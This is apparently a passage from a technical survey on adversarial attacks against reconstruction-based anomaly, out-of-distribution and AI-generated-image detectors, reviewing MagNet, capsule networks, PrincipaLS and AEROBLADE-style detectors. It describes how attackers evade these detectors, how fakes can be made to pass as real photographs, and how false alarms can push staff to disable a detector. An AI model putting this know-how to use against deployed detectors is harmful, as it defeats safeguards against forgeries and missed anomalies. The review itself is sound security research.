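In an adaptive attack, the attacker must change the classifier's label while keeping the reconstruction error below the detector's threshold. If the threshold lets 95% of normal images through, an attacker who starts from one of those only has to avoid adding enough error to cross the threshold.

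In the diagonal example, suppose the true boundary between two classes is at (2.5, 2.5), but the classifier assigns every point whose first coordinate exceeds 2 to the upper class. An oblivious attack on (1.9, 1.9) might raise only the first coordinate to reach (2.1, 1.9), a change of 0.2 with a reconstruction error of 0.14. An attacker who knows about the check can move along the diagonal to (2.1, 2.1) instead, which takes a change of 0.28 but leaves the error at zero. The classifier mislabels both points, but a detector with a threshold of 0.1 catches only the first.

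The second attack works because the classifier gets some points on the diagonal wrong. If it got them all right, the attacker would have to move the point past (2.5, 2.5), where it would really belong to the other class.

Results also depend on what the attacker knows. An attacker with white-box access has the trained networks and can calculate how any change to the image affects both the label and the error. A more limited attacker knows the detector's design and training data but not its weights. Meng and Chen call this a grey-box attack, while Qin and colleagues call a similar setting black-box.

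### MagNet and the secret autoencoder

Meng and Chen acknowledge that MagNet fails against an attacker with full knowledge. They argue that a classifier with a defence in front of it is still a classifier, so an attacker can search for its mistakes in the same way. When they aimed the Carlini-Wagner attack at MagNet's repair step on CIFAR-10, the classifier labelled at most 0.1% of the attacked images correctly.

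They proposed a remedy modelled on cryptography, where a cipher can be public as long as its key is secret. They trained eight autoencoders, with an extra training term to make them differ, and picked one at random at test time. Images made to defeat one autoencoder rarely defeated another, and accuracy was between 90.5% and 94.1% when the two were different. It was about 80% with a random pick, which could land on the attacked autoencoder.

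That 80% is close to what chance alone would produce. One time in eight, the attacker picks the right autoencoder and the attack succeeds. The other seven times, accuracy is about 93%, so the average is about 81%. The test doesn't measure detection by reconstruction error, because Meng and Chen removed the detectors so that the attack could run. Their attacker also targeted only one autoencoder at a time.

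Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, dropped that restriction. They trained their own autoencoders to MagNet's design, looked for images that got past all of them, and then tried those images on a MagNet whose weights they had not used, this time with the detectors in place. The table gives the mean Euclidean length of the change to the images with and without the defence.

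| Dataset | Success against MagNet | Change, no defence | Change, MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 |

These attacks were targeted, which made it harder for them to succeed. MagNet forced the attacker to change the images 37% more on MNIST and 50% more on CIFAR-10. But 0.45 is still a small change, about as large as the biggest change the weaker PGD attack could make in the tests of PRE.

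Carlini and Wagner also tested APE-GAN, a similar defence that repairs images before classification, and their attack succeeded every time. In one comparison, the attacked images were on average 4.3 away from the originals and the repaired versions were 5.8 away, so the repair network had enlarged the attacker's change instead of removing it. A network that pulls ordinary images towards the data manifold won't necessarily do the same for an image designed to mislead it.

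### When the image has to fit its new label

The strongest evidence in favour of reconstruction comes from Qin and colleagues, whose networks rebuild an image from its predicted class. To get a 4 classified as a 1 without being detected, an attacker needs an image that the network can rebuild well as a 1. Qin and colleagues' "reconstructive attack" uses full knowledge of the defence to search for an image with both a wrong label and a low reconstruction error.

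The table compares it with ordinary PGD on the capsule network. "Fooled" is the share of images that get the attacker's chosen wrong label, and "undetected" is the share that get that label and also escape the detector.

| Dataset | Label wanted | PGD: fooled | PGD: undetected | Reconstructive: fooled | Reconstructive: undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | one chosen label | 86% | 0% | 50.7% | 33.7% |
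| MNIST | any wrong label | 99% | 0% | 88.1% | 37.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | one chosen label | 55% | 10% | 53.7% | 29.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | any wrong label | 87% | 51% | 84.9% | 75.5% |
| SVHN | one chosen label | 84% | 46% | 82.0% | 79.2% |
| SVHN | any wrong label | 99% | 68% | 98.9% | 97.5% |

On MNIST, the reconstructive attack fools the classifier much less often than a standard attack, especially when the attacker wants one particular label. Qin and colleagues emphasize this drop, but it is only about two percentage points or less on the other two datasets, and the undetected share rises on all three. On SVHN, when any wrong label would do, the detector caught only 1.4% of the images that fooled the classifier, a lower rate than the roughly 5% of real house-number images it flags by mistake.

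The convolutional networks did worse. Between 68% and 88% of the attacks on MNIST went undetected, and at least 97.9% of those on SVHN.

Qin and colleagues argue that these rates make the capsule network look worse than it is. In a random sample of successful attacks that aimed to turn SVHN digits into 0s, many of the images had come to look like a 0. A person might also call such an image a 0, so a detector that lets it pass is arguably right. This rarely happened with the convolutional networks. Frosst and colleagues had seen the same effect earlier on SVHN. On Fashion-MNIST, they saw attacked images come to resemble trousers only with the capsule network, although the attack never turned a shoe into trousers for that network.

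So the resemblance does occur on colour images, at least on house numbers, but the evidence is the researchers' own visual impression. Neither paper includes human labels for the images or a count of how many had really changed class, so we can't say how far the 97.5% overstates the problem. The SVHN attack was also allowed to make changes large enough to redraw a digit. Qin and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 photographs too, with a limit of 8/255 per pixel value, but they based their claim of resemblance on SVHN and Fashion-MNIST.

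Secrecy helped more here than it did for MagNet, but the attacker was also weaker. This attacker had neither the classifier's weights nor the detector's and worked from a single substitute network. On MNIST, only 2.4% of the reconstructive attacks fooled the capsule network and escaped detection, compared with 24.9% for the convolutional network that rebuilds from the predicted class. Carlini and Wagner, whose attack on MagNet succeeded 99% of the time, knew the classifier exactly and aimed at many copies of the defence.

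### Giving an unfamiliar image a normal code

The attacks described so far start from a normal image. In *An Algorithm for Out-of-Distribution Attack to Neural Network Encoder*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2020) start from an OOD image, such as a chest X-ray or random noise, and change it until its latent code nearly matches that of a normal image. The altered image still looks like an X-ray or noise.

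Such images exist because an encoder discards information. One of the attacked classifiers reduces an image of 150,528 values to 512 features, so a vast number of images must share each code. In the diagonal example, where the encoder averages the two coordinates, (12, −8) has the same code, 2, as the ordinary point (2, 2).

Any score that depends only on the code gives the same value to two images with the same code. Liang and colleagues tested nine detection methods and report AUROCs close to 50. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and attacked noise images as the anomalies, the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues had an AUROC of 50.0 when the attack targeted the score itself. When the attack matched the features instead, the AUROC was 46.7 for the basic detector and 17.9 for a version that slightly alters each image before scoring. One detector resisted the attack. It models the density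 of the images themselves, so it has no compressed code to imitate.

A latent penalty alone is therefore useless against this attack. The reconstruction error should do better. If an X-ray has the same code as a photograph of Santa Claus, the decoder returns the same picture for both, and that picture looks nothing like the X-ray. In the diagonal example, (12, −8) is reconstructed as (2, 2), with an error of 14.1. Liang and colleagues made this argument but did not test it.

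The argument also gives a reason to combine the two terms. If an image has the same code as some normal image and also a low error, it must be close to that normal image's reconstruction, so it can't look very unfamiliar. In practice, though, a latent penalty only checks that a code is typical, not that it belongs to a real image. The blends of 0 and 1 that Bouman and Heskes found were reconstructed with almost no error, and their codes lay between those of two normal classes. The argument doesn't help against adversarial examples either, because they start close to a normal image.

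A normalizing flow never gives two images the same code, but an attacker can match a summary of the code. Liang and colleagues altered a picture of a coloured spiral until its likelihood under a Glow model matched that of any given face. For 160 faces and 160 altered spirals, the two sets of likelihoods were almost identical. The length of a code is also a single number, so an attacker could probably match it and avoid the penalty in PRE. Osada and colleagues did not test PRE against an adaptive attacker.

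### Training detectors to resist attacks

Adversarial training, or training a network on attacked images, is a common way to make a classifier more robust. *ARAE* (Salehi, Arya and colleagues, 2020) applied it to an autoencoder. For each normal image, it searched for the small change that moved the latent code furthest, then trained the network to keep the code in place despite this change and return the clean image.

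Their main aim was to detect ordinary anomalies better. They reasoned that features which survive such changes are more likely to be specific to the normal class. When 8 was the normal digit, a denoising autoencoder reproduced a 1 faithfully, while theirs turned it into an 8. Without any attack, their autoencoder had an AUROC of 84.8 at detecting bleeding in head scans and 97.0 at detecting brain tumours. The autoregressive model of Abati and colleagues scored 81.6 and 95.6. The datasets have only 200 and 253 images, so these differences are not very reliable.

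Lo, Oza and Patel (2021), in *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection*, attack both normal images and anomalies. They object that Salehi and colleagues attacked only normal images, and that an earlier defence called APAE was tested only against attacks on anomalies. Attacking both kinds can succeed where attacking either alone fails. Suppose normal images have an error of 1, anomalies have an error of 3, and an attack can shift any error by 1.5. Raising the normal error to 2.5 or lowering the anomalous error to 1.5 still leaves anomalies with the higher error, but doing both gives normal images the higher error.

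Their defence, PrincipaLS, reduces the latent code to a few principal components learned in training, which should discard most of what an attacker adds. This reduction would harm a classifier that must distinguish many classes, but a novelty detector only needs to represent the normal class. They combine it with adversarial training and report that it made seven detectors more robust across eight attacks and five datasets without harming detection on unaltered images.

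*Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2025) later tested these defences against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The table gives the AUROC under attack, with Deep SVDD as an example of an undefended detector.

| Dataset | Deep SVDD | APAE | PrincipaLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 15.4 | 28.6 | 77.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 48.1 | 12.3 | 67.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.6 | 2.0 | 29.6 |
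| CIFAR-100 | 14.3 | 0.9 | 24.6 |
| SVHN | 4.3 | 0.3 | 8.9 |

PrincipaLS keeps a useful part of its detection ability on grey images. On colour images it beats the alternatives but is still much worse than guessing. The paper proposes a competing method, which is a reason for some caution about the exact figures, but the gap between grey and colour images is too wide for that to explain. The gap also matches what Qin and colleagues found with a different kind of detector.

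### Detectors that treat a low error as suspicious

Some detectors of AI-generated images flag low reconstruction error rather than high, because an image generator's own autoencoder tends to reconstruct that generator's images more accurately than real photographs. An attacker who wants to pass off a fake as a photograph therefore has to raise its error.

Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, attacked three detectors that use the error directly, without a trained classifier. They altered only the fakes. The AUROC generally fell to 50 or below once the attack could change each pixel value by 3/255 or 4/255. Ricker and Fischer helped create AEROBLADE, one of the three detectors, so they had no obvious interest in making it look weak. They tested on only 300 fakes and 100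 photographs.

The attacker needs little inside information, because the autoencoders of many generators are public. Attacks on one generator's autoencoder also worked against detectors that used another's. JPEG compression and blurring didn't stop the attacks, although very light compression helped the detectors slightly. Demchenko and colleagues describe the changes to the images as imperceptible overall, but concede that the more effective of their two attacks is also more noticeable.

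RDD, the newest of the three detectors, can also measure how well a diffusion model restores an image's latent code after noise is added to it. On images from the generator Midjourney, this latent score was close to chance without an attack and became more reliable as the attacker's changes to the image grew, because the attack had pushed the codes into a region that the diffusion model hadn't learned. This gives some support for checking the code as well as the error, but the attacker wasn't trying to fool the latent score. The improvement was also much weaker against the attack that raised the reconstruction error directly.

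*Fragile Reconstruction* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one behind READ, tested AEROBLADE and two detectors that pass the reconstruction error to a trained classifier, DIRE and LaRE². The attacks targeted both photographs and fakes from four generators. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, accuracy fell to nearly 0%, so almost every fake was classified as real and almost every photograph as fake.

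Attacks made on one detector also worked on the others. When the attacker knew neither the target's detection method nor the generator whose images the target was trained on, average accuracy was between 49% and 52%. Half the images were fakes, so this is no better than guessing. Jiang and colleagues found that the detectors put nearly all images into one class. The detectors were therefore useless at their existing thresholds, but their scores might still rank some fakes correctly, which accuracy doesn't measure. Random noise of the same maximum size reduced accuracy less. On images from the generator FLUX, it left DIRE at about 85% accuracy and LaRE² at about 75%.

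They then tried two standard defences. The first, purification, adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, which is meant to remove the attack too. Accuracy stayed near 50% in most settings. Purification also cut accuracy on unaltered images to 62.8% for DIRE, 51.1% for LaRE² and 53.8% for AEROBLADE, because it erased the slight differences in error that these detectors rely on.

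The second defense was adversarial training, which failed for DIRE and partly worked for LaRE². It doesn't apply to AEROBLADE, which has no classifier to train. The table gives accuracy after this training.

| Generator | DIRE, unaltered | DIRE, attacked | LaRE², unaltered | LaRE², attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADM | 64.4% | 0.0% | 74.0% | 23.1% |
| FLUX | 85.6% | 0.0% | 98.1% | 90.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.4% | 0.0% | 76.0% | 27.9% |
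| VQDM | 76.4% | 3.4% | 75.5% | 38.5% |

Jiang and colleagues attribute the failure to a weak signal. DIRE's reconstruction errors are already small, and the attack changed the error map by about 90% of the map's size. This is plausible but may not be the whole explanation, because the training took shortcuts to save computation. For DIRE, they altered the error map directly instead of the image, and for LaRE² they ignored part of how the error responds to a change. Full adversarial training might do better, and the 90.3% on FLUX shows that the approach can sometimes work.

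### What carries over to out-of-distribution detection

The 2026 results don't directly apply to hiding an OOD image, because the attacker has to lower its error, which is generally harder than raising it. An attacker can raise the error without limit by adding detail the model can't reproduce. Lowering it requires moving the image towards something the model can reproduce, and the error can't go below zero. With PCA, a change to the image can lower the error by no more than the change's length, so a change of length 1.7 can't hide a house number whose error is 5 above the threshold. Deep networks don't guarantee this limit, but the example shows why the collapse of AEROBLADE is weak evidence about far-OOD pairs such as faces and house numbers.

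An attacker can still lower the error. Jiang and colleagues lowered the error of photographs so that AEROBLADE would classify them as fakes, and Lo and colleagues designed their attack to lower the error of anomalies. An attacker also has more freedom with an OOD image than with an adversarial example, because an unfamiliar image can change a great deal and remain unfamiliar, while an altered stop sign must still look like a stop sign. The blind spots that Bouman and Heskes found in digit autoencoders are in effect the result of searching for OOD images with low error, with no limit on how much the image can change.

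An attacker can also cause false alarms in an OOD detector by raising the reconstruction error of normal images, which is easier than lowering it. If a hospital's detector starts rejecting ordinary scans, the staff may raise the threshold or turn the detector off, and real anomalies will then pass.

It is harder to predict whether an attack on one detector will work on another. The autoencoders behind the AI-image detectors all learned to reproduce images of almost any kind, which may be why an attack on one works on the others. OOD detectors trained on different normal data have less in common. However, MagNet's autoencoders were all trained on the same public dataset, and keeping their weights secret did not protect them from Carlini and Wagner's attack.
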